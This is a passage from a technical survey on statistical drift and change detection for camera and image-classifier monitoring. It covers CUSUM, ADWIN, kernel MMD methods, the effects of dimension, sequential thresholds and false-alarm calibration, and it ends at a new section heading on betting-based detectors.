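with an alarm when $m_t$ passes a threshold $\lambda$. Here $x_t$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct frame. An allowance $a$ of 0.05 and a threshold of 10 give a delay of roughly 200 frames after a long stable period. The average run length is at least 900,000 frames, or about eight hours, if the running average has settled at 5%.

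Both methods need a guess about how the past should count. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data set the length of the window instead. Their detector, ADWIN, tries many ways of cutting its window of $n$ recent observations into an older part of length $n_0$ and a newer part of length $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and drops the older part. One version of the limit is

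$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the window and $\delta$ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. With $\delta = 0.002$, ADWIN detects the rise from 5% to 15% after about 670 frames if it has 1,000 earlier frames, and after about 370 if it has 54,000. A long history helps ADWIN because it makes the older average more precise. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, though, since a probability of 0.002 at every frame would allow a false alarm every 17 seconds on the camera. Actual false alarms are much rarer, because the limit is conservative.

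All these delays are measured in labelled frames. If annotators label one frame in a thousand, 370 labelled frames correspond to 3.4 hours of driving, plus annotation time. Page-Hinkley and ADWIN can also run without labels on numbers such as the detector's confidence, but they then detect changes in confidence, which can stay high while accuracy falls.

### Comparing samples with a kernel

Stored reference data can take the place of a known $f_0$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions through a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that gives the similarity of two observations. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$, then

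$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the third is the average similarity between them. For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$, the result is zero only when the distributions are identical. MMD can therefore respond to a change in spread or shape as well as in the mean.

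With reference scores of 0 and 1 and new scores of 3 and 4, the similarity within each pair is $e^{-0.5} = 0.6065$. The four similarities between old and new scores average 0.0395, so the estimate is $0.6065 + 0.6065 - 2 \times 0.0395 = 1.134$. If the new scores are 0.2 and 0.9 instead, the estimate is $0.7827 + 0.6065 - 2 \times 0.8421 = -0.295$. An estimate from four scores can be negative even though the true squared distance can't, and the estimates average zero when the distribution hasn't changed.

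Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, put a small MMD estimate where CUSUM has the log-likelihood ratio. Their procedure works on two observations at a time:

1. Take the two newest observations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and draw two reference observations, $y_1$ and $y_2$.
2. Compute $v = k(x_1,x_2) + k(y_1,y_2) - k(x_1,y_2) - k(x_2,y_1) - a$, where $a$ is a small positive allowance.
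3. Replace the running sum $Z$ with $\max(0, Z + v)$ and raise an alarm if it exceeds $h$.

Before a change, $v$ averages $-a$, so the sum stays low. After the change, $v$ averages $\text{MMD}^2 - a$, so the sum rises if the squared distance exceeds the allowance $a$. The designer has to choose a kernel and an allowance but doesn't have to describe the fault.

In a simulated stream, the variance of normally distributed data rose from 1 to 4 at observation 200. The kernel CUSUM, with $a = 1/40$ and $h = 5$, raised an alarm at observation 225. An ordinary CUSUM, given both distributions and a threshold of 10, raised one at 212. The two methods differ more than these delays suggest, because the thresholds allow very different rates of false alarms. The ordinary CUSUM's average run length is at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 observations. Assuming the Gaussian kernel above, Siegmund's approximation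 gives the kernel CUSUM an average run length of only about 300 observations and an average delay of about 95, so the delay of 25 was lucky. Matching the run length of 22,000 would require a threshold near 23 and increase the average delay to about 600 observations, nearly fifty times the ordinary CUSUM's.

Some of this loss comes from using only two observations at a time, which keeps computation low but makes each estimate noisy. Flynn and Yoo also simulated four kinds of change in four-dimensional data, using 5,000 streams to estimate each run length or delay. A shift in the mean was easiest to detect, followed by a rise in the variance of all four components and then of one random component. A change from a bell curve to a uniform distribution was hardest. In every case the delay grew roughly with the logarithm of the average run length, as it does for CUSUM.

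Their proven limits are too loose for choosing a threshold. In their illustration, $\text{MMD}^2$ is 1/6, the allowance is 1/32 and the kernel never exceeds 0.5. A threshold that guarantees an average run length of 10,000 observations then guarantees a delay of at most about 16,300, which is longer than the run length. An operator would do better to set the threshold by running the detector on recorded normal data.

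### Why dimension matters

A neural network may represent an image by a thousand features. In *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) studied how detection changes as the number of dimensions $d$ grows while the size of the change stays fixed, as measured by the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of the divergences in both directions. Their detectors monitor the log-likelihood of each observation under the normal distribution $f_0$, a common way to reduce many numbers to one when $f_1$ is unknown.

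For Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Each dimension adds random variation to the squared distance, so the variance of the log-likelihood is $d/2$. The change shifts the average log-likelihood by an amount bounded independently of $d$. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared shift divided by the variance, is therefore at most $C/d$, where $C$ depends only on the size of the change.

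Monitoring the log-likelihood detects a shift in one feature much later when there are many features. Suppose one feature shifts by one standard deviation, the others stay the same, and all are independent. The average log-likelihood falls by 0.5, while its standard deviation is 2.2 with 10 features and 22 with 1,000. With one false alarm a day on the camera, the CUSUM delay formula gives about 590 frames (20 seconds) for 10 features and about 59,000 frames (33 minutes) for 1,000. A CUSUM designed for the feature that shifts would take about 30 frames in both cases. With 1,000 features, the log-likelihood takes longer because it also includes the variation of the 999 features that did not shift.

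Alippi and colleagues checked the theory by comparing 500 observations from before a change with 500 from after it. On real measurements of wines and particle collisions, the probability of detecting a change of fixed size had almost halved once the data reached about ten dimensions. In simulations, the loss appeared even when the detector used the exact $f_0$. Estimating $f_0$ from training data made the loss worse, especially when the amount of training data did not grow with $d$.

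The theorem assumes that the total size of the change stays fixed as $d$ grows. If each extra dimension adds evidence of the change, the total grows with $d$ and detection can become easier. Heavy mud probably alters hundreds of features at once, so the theorem does not imply that a long feature list will hide it. The result is more worrying for a fault that affects only a few features. For a fixed shift in the mean, the signal-to-noise ratio of the kernel CUSUM's estimate also falls in proportion to $1/d$ when its Gaussian kernel is wide enough to give useful similarities between long feature lists.

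### Shrinking images before testing them

A natural response is to reduce each image to fewer dimensions before testing for drift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). It used two-sample tests, which compare one batch of new data with one batch of reference data. Because these are single tests rather than continuous monitors, the paper reports detection rates for a given batch size and does not measure average run length.

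The representations included raw pixels and 32-number summaries from principal component analysis, random projections and autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it). Two others were the class probabilities and the predicted class from a classifier trained on the reference data. Another method trained a domain classifier to tell new images from reference images, and counted better-than-chance accuracy as evidence of a shift.

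For the lists of numbers, they tried MMD on the whole list and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on each number separately. With $K$ separate tests, they required at least one p-value below $0.05/K$, to keep the overall false-alarm probability at or below 5%. The shifts included noise, rotated and enlarged images, adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a classifier) and the removal of images from one class.

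| Representation and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components, separate tests | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Class probabilities, separate tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
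| Class probabilities, MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |

Testing each class probability separately worked best overall, and a deployed classifier already produces these probabilities. But no representation was best with every test. With MMD, an untrained autoencoder beat the class probabilities, so part of the benefit may come from reducing the number of dimensions rather than from what the network has learned. Keeping only the predicted class more than halved the detection rate at 100 images.

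Detection rates averaged over all shifts also hide large differences between shifts. Using a separate test for each class probability, Rabanser and colleagues detected strong image distortions in 70% of cases with 100 images. They detected the removal of images from one class in only 7% of cases with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. A hospital that produces 100 images a day would need more than three months to collect 10,000.

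The tests also detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference did not seem to harm the classifier, but an operator who used the training set as reference data could get an alarm from ordinary test images.

### Learning the gradient of the density

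Another approach keeps CUSUM's structure and has a neural network learn a substitute for the densities. A probability density $f$ for images is difficult to write down, partly because it must integrate to 1 over all possible images. The gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla \log f(x)$, avoids this difficulty because multiplying $f$ by a constant leaves the gradient unchanged. Researchers call this gradient the "score", but it is unrelated to the single-number scores that a monitor follows.

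Chen, Moushegian and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals*, extended an existing gradient-based CUSUM to several streams. For each observation it computes the Hyvärinen score,

$$H(x,f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla \log f(x)\|^2 + \Delta \log f(x),$$

where $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives over all dimensions. The running sum then grows by $\lambda\,[H(x,f_0) - H(x,f_1)]$ and resets at zero. For bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and $\delta$, the difference in brackets is $\delta(x-\delta/2)$, exactly the increment of the classical CUSUM.

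The constant $\lambda$ makes $e^{\lambda[H(x,f_0)-H(x,f_1)]}$ average 1 before the change. As with a likelihood ratio, a threshold $b$ then guarantees an average run length of at least $e^b$ for one stream, or $e^b$ divided by the number of streams for several. The delay is approximately

$$\frac{b}{\lambda D_F(f_1\|f_0)}, \qquad D_F(f_1\|f_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{f_1}\|\nabla\log f_1(x) - \nabla\log f_0(x)\|^2.$$

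The method needs the gradients and second derivatives for both the normal data and the fault, but not normalised densities. It suits known faults with recorded examples and does not solve the problem of unforeseen faults.

In a synthetic example with three ten-dimensional streams, the formula gives a delay of 6.4 steps when the average run length is at least 50. That would allow a false alarm every 1.7 seconds on the camera. Under the same formula, limiting false alarms to one a day would raise the delay to only about 20 steps.

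Chen and colleagues also used real frames from a public webcam in Dublin's Temple Bar district, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They assembled three artificial streams of ordinary daytime frames and switched one to frames from a music night after 1,000 steps. That stream's sum rose sharply while the other two stayed near zero. They published no detection delays or false-alarm rates for the video. The test was fairly easy, since the network had trained on images from both conditions and the switch was from daytime to a pub night. It shows that the gradients can work on images, but a thin film of dirt would be much harder to detect.

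### Frozen features and adaptive thresholds

Pretrained vision models make it possible to monitor images without training on examples of the fault. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used DINOv3, a family of general-purpose image networks, to signal to a continuously learning model that its data had changed. DINOv3's weights stay frozen, so its features do not shift while that model learns.

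*LargeMonitor* passes each batch of images through DINOv3 and compares the features with those of recent images in a buffer. The comparison uses centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similar the patterns of variation are in two sets of features. If $C_t$ is this similarity, the detector computes

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\tilde{\mu}_t - C_t) - \kappa_d\tilde{\sigma}_t\bigr),$$

where $\tilde{\mu}_t$ is the recent median similarity and $\tilde{\sigma}_t$ its typical deviation. This is a CUSUM for falling similarity, and the alarm comes when $S_t$ exceeds a chosen multiple of $\tilde{\sigma}_t$. After an alarm the detector resets its baseline, and a second model that handles both images and text tries to name the cause.

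Yuan and colleagues report that the detector found every task boundary in their main demonstrations. They compare networks by "cumulative regret", which rises with late and missed detections, and do not report delays or false-alarm rates separately. On CORe50, a dataset where the objects stay the same while their surroundings change, only the largest network, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached zero regret. The three smaller networks, with 21 to 300 million parameters, never got below 3. A car or a small robot may not have the computing power to run the largest network alongside its normal work.

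No threshold setting was best on all four image collections, although Yuan and colleagues present the "zero-shot" detector as needing no tuning for each dataset. With the largest network, a threshold multiple of 4 gave zero regret on two collections but 15 and 5 on the other two. A multiple of 8 gave 2, 8, 1 and 0.

*High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on thresholds. Its detector splits a sliding window, typically of 50 observations, into an older and a newer half, and projects both onto hundreds or thousands of random directions. Along each direction it computes the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. The score is the average of these distances. This method avoids the heavy computation of a Wasserstein distance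 in the full space, because numbers along a line can be sorted quickly.

The detector sets its alarm limit by fitting a Gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to the distances along the different directions and smoothing the fit over recent windows. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a high quantile of that curve, often the 95% point. The method keeps a cumulative sum, but the past total appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. An alarm therefore depends on the newest distances rather than on accumulated evidence, so the method works more like a Shewhart chart with a moving limit than like CUSUM. It should be relatively weak at detecting small, lasting shifts.

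On 15 MNIST streams in which the digit changed every 200 images, the new method detected changes after an average of 11.8 images, with 0.13 false alarms per stream, or about two in roughly 12,000 images. A competing detector based on a neural-network classifier was faster, at 6.5 images, but had 0.33 false alarms per stream. On recordings of human movement from the HASC challenge, the new method had the shortest average delay of the online methods, at 39 observations, and the fewest false alarms, at 0.09 per stream. On a single stream from office-occupancy sensors, its average delay was 52 observations, and it raised four false alarms.

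Jacob and colleagues tuned their detector to avoid false alarms and accept that it therefore misses some real changes. Under the Gamma curve they derive for a pure shift in the mean, the 95% point is 3.84 times the average distance, so small increases do not reach it. They also caution that the quantile adjusts the limit but does not guarantee an error rate, because successive windows overlap and real data may not fit the curve.

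### What one score loses

It is tempting to conclude that pretrained features solve the dimension problem. They do help when they bring out a change that was hard to see in the pixels. But features are computed from the image, so they can't contain more evidence of a change than the image does. In the notation of CUSUM, if $s$ is any function of the image, then

$$D(f_1^{s}\|f_0^{s}) \le D(f_1\|f_0),$$

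where $f_0^s$ and $f_1^s$ are the distributions of $s$ before and after the change. Since the best achievable delay is inversely proportional to this divergence, discarding information can only lengthen it. What good features can do is make the remaining evidence easier to use with limited reference data.

The network's training determines which evidence remains. A network trained to recognise a car in any weather may learn to discard signs of rain, although the operator may want to detect rain. Becker and colleagues' results on damaged photographs fit this explanation, because a small network trained to recognise degradation did much better than general-purpose scores on the same detector's features.

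Reducing a feature list to a single score can lose still more information. Suppose a monitor uses the distance between a frame's features and the reference average, and the camera freezes on an ordinary street scene. Every new frame then has the same normal distance, so a CUSUM for rising distances raises no alarm. The standard form of *LargeMonitor*'s similarity measure subtracts the mean from each batch of features, so it would not respond to a fault that shifted all the feature lists by the same amount. Alippi and colleagues point out that distance also misses some changes in the correlations between features.

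A monitor could instead run two CUSUMs on each feature, one for each direction of change, or 2,000 in total for 1,000 features. Keeping the total at one false alarm a day raises each threshold by $\log 2{,}000 \approx 7.6$, from 14.8 to 22.4. If one feature shifts by one standard deviation, the delay is about 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for the distance score. This approach resembles the separate tests that worked well for Rabanser and colleagues.

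The advantage depends on how the change is spread across the features. If a shift of the same total size is spread evenly over all 1,000 features, each moves by only 0.03 standard deviations. Even CUSUMs designed for shifts that small would take about 45,000 frames, or 25 minutes, to detect it. A single CUSUM along the right combination of features would still take only 30 frames, but choosing that combination in advance requires knowing what the fault will look like.

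## False alarms when tests run continuously, 2019 to 2026

The run lengths calculated for CUSUM assume a single monitor, independent scores and a designer who knows exactly what normal scores look like. Monitors in cars and hospitals rarely meet all three conditions. Many also repeat a test meant for a single comparison, so a detector with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate can raise several false alarms a minute.

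### Repeating a test made for one comparison

Suppose a hospital compares each day's images with its reference data and raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. On any day without a change, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, and the average run length (the mean time to a false alarm) is 20 days. A camera recording 30 frames per second that runs the same test on every block of 64 frames gives a false alarm every 43 seconds on average.

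The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, as Rabanser and colleagues did for separate features. With 30 daily tests at a level of 0.05/30, or 0.17%, the chance of any false alarm in the month is at most 5%, even if the tests are dependent. But someone has to fix the number of tests in advance. The camera tests 40,500 blocks a day, so a 5% chance of a false alarm per day already requires a level of about one in a million, and no equal division works for a monitor that runs indefinitely. (Betting-based detectors offer guarantees for that case.)

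False alarms build up more slowly when tests share data than when they are independent. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations with no change. After every observation from the 20th onwards, they ran a 5% test on all the data so far. About 23% of the series gave at least one false alarm, compared with the 98% expected from 81 independent tests. The 23% figure is still almost five times the nominal rate, and it would keep rising in a longer series.

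In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several detectors on four kinds of simulated stream, with ten streams of each kind. At default settings, the Drift Detection Method gave false alarms in 65% of runs, its variant EDDM in all of them, ADWIN in 18% and Page-Hinkley in 13%. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on unchanged streams. None of the settings tried achieved this for the Drift Detection Method or EDDM, and Page-Hinkley needed a threshold so high that it missed every change of one kind.

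The right threshold also depends on how long the monitor will run. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, tested a detector that tracks a classifier's accuracy on each class separately. With a standard threshold for each check, the detector gave a false alarm in between 8% and 68% of simulated runs that contained no change, depending on how quickly it discounted old data. In one setting, limiting false alarms to 5% of runs required a threshold of 12.0 for runs of 1,000 observations and 20.8 for runs of 3,000.

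### Sequential thresholds for image classifiers

Ackerman, Dube and Farchi set a detection threshold that accounts for repeated testing. They trained a network on one type of image, such as animals, and then fed it 120 batches of 16 images. From the 60th batch, they replaced the first type with another, such as plants, either at once or gradually over about 20 batches. For each batch, they averaged the features from the layer before the output, and the detector used only the distance between this average and the training average.

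Their earlier method ran a 5% test after every batch, comparing the older and newer halves of the last 40 distances. The new one used an existing technique called the change point model. It splits the whole history at every possible point, finds the split with the largest difference $W_t$ between the two parts, and compares $W_t$ with a threshold $h_t$. Simulation sets the thresholds so that

$$P(W_t > h_t \mid \text{no change and no earlier alarm}) = \alpha.$$

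The chance of a first false alarm is then $\alpha$ at every check, so the average run length is $1/\alpha$. At the commonly used value of 0.05, a false alarm would occur every 20 batches on average, so $\alpha$ has to be far smaller than in a single test.

The table averages the results over 15 pairs of image types. The sequential method gave no false alarms in any of them.

| Change | Distance measure | Delay, repeated test | Delay, sequential | False share of alarms, repeated test |
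|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Kullback-Leibler | 14.3 batches | 19.6 batches | 9% |
| Gradual | Cosine | 12.6 batches | 18.1 batches | 32% |
| Abrupt | Kullback-Leibler | 5.7 batches | 6.9 batches | 41% |
| Abrupt | Cosine | 5.7 batches | 7.0 batches | 49% |

To weigh delay against false alarms, Ackerman and colleagues defined a loss. Each false alarm costs $C_1$ and a missed change costs $C_2$. In its standard form, a detection in the $m$-th batch after the change costs

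$$C_2\left(1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1+p_j)^{-(m-j)/m}\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of new images in batch $j$. The cost therefore rises faster when the change is more obvious. With equal penalties, the sequential method had the lower average loss in all four comparisons. The repeated test did better only when a false alarm cost very little.

The formula penalizes even short delays heavily, though. For an abrupt change, the penalty simplifies to $C_2(1 - 2^{-(m-1)/2})$, which reaches half its maximum in the third batch and 88% in the seventh. A detection after ten batches scores almost the same as no detection, so false alarms account for most of the difference between the methods. Each run also had only 59 batches before the change, too few to show how the sequential method would behave over months of operation.

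### Keeping the false-alarm rate constant

Two detectors with the same average run length can raise false alarms at very different times. A detector with a sliding window usually can't raise an alarm until the window is full. If its threshold is fixed, false alarms are most likely in the first few tests after that, because later windows consist mostly of observations that have already been tested without raising an alarm.

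*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) sets thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step. False alarms are then memoryless, so a long quiet period doesn't change the chance of the next one. With an average run length of 5,000 observations, the chance of a false alarm in the next 100 is always 2%. About 63% of runs still end before observation 5,000, because a few very long runs pull up the average.

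Their calibration needs only $N$ reference observations and a window length $W$:

1. Pick $N-2W+1$ reference observations at random as a comparison set. The remaining $2W-1$ form a short simulated stream with no change.
2. Slide the window along this stream. At each of its $W$ positions, compute the distance from the comparison set, for example with MMD.
3. Repeat this for thousands of random splits. Set the first threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the simulated streams exceeds it, and discard those streams.
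4. Set the second threshold from the surviving streams in the same way, discard those that exceed it, and continue to the last position.

Discarding streams that raise an alarm accounts for the overlap between windows, because a real detector runs its second test only if the first raised no alarm. The threshold stays constant after $W$ tests because the amount of information the window contains from earlier tests stops growing.

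The comparison set should also be separate from the simulated stream. An image in both would match itself perfectly, which would make the estimated normal MMD, and therefore the threshold, too low. The error grows with the number of dimensions because different images are seldom close to each other in high dimensions.

In simulations with target run lengths from 128 to 1,024, the actual average run lengths were within about 1% of the target. Two earlier methods missed the target by roughly 20% on average. One of them produced run lengths about 30% too long at a target of 128 and about 30% too short at 1,024, so a single correction factor would not have fixed it. For detectors based on MMD, the better calibration did not slow detection.

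Cobb and colleagues also tested tissue scans, using three hospitals as normal data and a fourth as the change. They compressed each scan to 32 numbers and aimed for an average of 5,000 scans before a false alarm. Over 15,000 runs, the average was 4,949. Detection took 52.8 scans after the switch to the fourth hospital, which is a strong result for a change that is hard to see. However, the calibration draws scans in random order and assumes that they are independent, an assumption that does not hold for neighbouring video frames.

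### Many features and many cameras

A monitor that tests each of 14 features at the 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm per check if the features are independent. Bonferroni correction lowers this to 5% by testing each feature at 0.05/14, or 0.36%.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 features. The data were tabular, but engineers could apply the same detectors to image features. One was the population stability index, a common industry measure that divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share in each bin:

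$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the reference share and $q_i$ the new one. The alarm limit was the customary 0.2. Adversarial validation is a form of domain classifier, and LSDD measures the squared difference between two densities. The table gives the average number of alarm days out of 30 when nothing had changed.

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
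|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The index is unreliable for small batches because it adds up chance differences across the bins. With ten equal bins, a large reference set and no change, its average is roughly $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ records. That is 0.18 for 50 records, close to the limit of 0.2, but only 0.045 for 200. The false-alarm rate at a fixed limit therefore depends on the batch size.

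A detector can raise few false alarms because it also misses real drift. With 200 records a day, Singh gradually raised the recorded ages by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, the population stability index on 84%, and MMD with its default settings on none.

Singh writes that Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. However, the paper's tables show identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction at every batch size, and they give no detection rates for the corrected tests. The paper also gives 0.05/14 as 0.007, about twice the true value. MMD and LSDD test all 14 features together, so there was no reason to divide by 14 for those tests.

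The uncorrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov counts are suspicious too. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would raise an alarm on about 15 days out of 30, but the reported counts are only 0.2 to 0.4 days. Perhaps the corrected and uncorrected versions both used the corrected threshold. The experiment is good evidence against using the population stability index with small batches, but it can't show the benefits or drawbacks of Bonferroni correction.

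Running the same monitor on many cameras multiplies false alarms in the same way. If 1,000 cars each drive an hour a day, and each car's CUSUM gives one false alarm per 24 hours of driving, the maker receives about 42 false alarms a day. Reducing this to one a day across the fleet delays detection of a one-sigma smear by only about eight frames.

The maker may also want to know what share of the reported cars have a problem. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no detector with a finite average run length can limit the share of false reports in every situation. If no camera has changed and the engineer waits for the first report, everything in that report is false, however long it took to arrive. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that the stricter alternative keeps raising its thresholds over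 time, so a change that happens late can take very long to detect.

As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas divide the expected false share by the expected monitoring time. If the engineer expects to monitor for 30 days and accepts a false share of 10%, the limit is $0.1/30$ per day. This limit also guarantees an average of at least 300 days before the first false report when no camera has changed. One of their procedures lowers the threshold when several streams show evidence of change at once, which would help in cases such as when a faulty batch of lenses affects many cars.

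### Errors in the reference data

A CUSUM adds any error in its estimate of the mean under normal conditions to its sum at every frame. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, an estimate that is 0.1 standard deviations too low cuts the average time to a false alarm from 938 frames to 415, by Siegmund's formula. The same error does more harm when the CUSUM is set to give fewer false alarms. The next table starts from CUSUMs set to give one false alarm a day on the camera.

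| Estimated mean too low by | CUSUM designed for a 1σ shift | CUSUM designed for a 0.5σ shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 0.05σ | 7.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 0.1σ | 2.2 hours | 25 minutes |

Designing a CUSUM for the smallest shift that matters works well when the mean under normal operation is well known, but it also makes the CUSUM most sensitive to an error in that mean. If the estimate is 0.1 standard deviations too high, false alarms become rarer, but the second CUSUM takes about 147 frames instead of 94 to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations.

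An estimate of the normal mean from 100 independent reference frames is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations, and reducing that error to 0.01 takes 10,000 frames. A carmaker can collect that many, but they will not help if the normal mean differs slightly from camera to camera because of the lens or mounting.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUMs with a target run length of 100. With 50 reference observations, more than a fifth of the charts had a true run length below 50. To correct this, they drew artificial reference sets from the real one, measured how much the required threshold varied between them, and raised the threshold to allow for this variation. About 90% of the adjusted charts then reached the target, with only slightly longer detection delays.

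In *CUSUM Average Run Length*, Lombard and Hawkins (2019) prefer self-starting charts, which update the estimated mean and standard deviation with every observation. For independent, normally distributed data, these charts have exactly the same average run length as charts with known parameters if the operator collects fresh starting data after every alarm. Lombard and Hawkins therefore reject the criticism that some users are stuck with an unlucky reference set.

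For learned perception systems, Gandy and Kvaløy's guarantee is more relevant. A maker often uses one reference set for years and for every car in the fleet, so errors from a set that is unrepresentative by chance do not average out. A self-starting chart also absorbs gradual drift into its estimate of normal, which makes it less suited to detecting dirt that builds up over months.

### Dependence between frames

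A simple model of dependence is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each score is a fraction $\lambda$ of the previous score plus fresh random noise (and a constant, if the mean is not zero). The correlation between neighbouring frames is then $\lambda$, and the variance of a long average is larger than for independent frames by the factor

$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 0.9$ the factor is 19, so 19 frames contain about as much information on the mean as one independent frame. Because 25 frames is still fairly short, the variance of their average is only about 12 times the independent value, which raises the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.70. The alarm limit of 1, which gave one false alarm a month under independence, now gives one about every 11 seconds.

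Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, describe a remedy that uses the part of each score that the previous one does not predict:

$$r_t = x_t - \lambda x_{t-1}.$$

These residuals are independent in the autoregressive model, so if only the mean changes, a CUSUM on them can use the usual thresholds for independent data.

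Correlated frames carry less information about a shift than independent ones, so detection is slower even with the correct threshold. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a lasting one-sigma shift in the score moves the residual by only 0.23 of its own standard deviation. At one false alarm a day, Siegmund's formula gives a detection delay of about 385 frames, or 13 seconds, compared with less than one second for independent frames.

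Using only one frame per second is a cruder solution. The correlation between the remaining frames is 0.04, and an ordinary CUSUM with one false alarm a day takes about 19 seconds to detect the same shift. The extra six seconds may be acceptable because this method doesn't require modeling the dependence.

Real streams also have slower patterns, such as an hour of rain or a season, which neither remedy removes. Prati and de Faria set thresholds on shuffled data from an electricity market and from airline records, then ran the detectors on the data in their original order. Between 68% and 99% of runs gave a false alarm. Dependence explains only part of this, because the original order also preserves real changes over time. For a camera, testing a threshold on whole recorded drives would be safer than testing it on shuffled frames.

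### Filling a window and computing the test

When a detector tests separate windows, the wait for each one to fill depends on how quickly images arrive:

| Window | Camera, 30 frames per second | Drone, one image per second | Hospital, 100 images a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 images | 0.5 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 hours |
| 32 images | 1.1 seconds | 32 seconds | 8 hours |
| 64 images | 2.1 seconds | 64 seconds | 15 hours |

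A change usually comes partway through a window, so the first window with only post-change images ends, on average, about one and a half window lengths after the change.

Computing the test also takes time. In their study of aerial photographs, Almansour and Tonguz timed only this step, excluding running the classifier and extracting its features. Outlier methods that test one image at a time were weak on accuracy but took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, well within the 33 milliseconds between video frames.

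Results for tests on windows depended on the software as well as the statistics. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi Detect than in NannyML, both open-source libraries. The GPU versions of MMD and LSDD were faster than the tests that ran on the CPU. Alibi Detect's Cramér-von Mises test did well even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance did poorly with small windows.

A sliding window shortens the wait for an alarm, since the detector can raise one before new images fill the window. Cobb and colleagues' detector needed an average of 52.8 scans to raise an alarm with a window of 100. But a sliding window on the camera requires a test every 33 milliseconds, so each test must finish within that time. Their method updates the MMD estimate at each step instead of recalculating it, which reduces the number of operations from order $N^2$ to order $N$.

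Smaller separate windows also shorten the wait, but they mean more tests. At a 5% significance level, windows of 64 frames give about 84 false alarms per hour on the camera, and windows of 16 frames give about 338. Limiting either to one false alarm a day requires a level thousands of times stricter, and detection rates measured at ordinary levels do not show how many changes the test would still find at the stricter level.

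## Betting-based detectors with guaranteed false-alarm limits, 2003 to 2026

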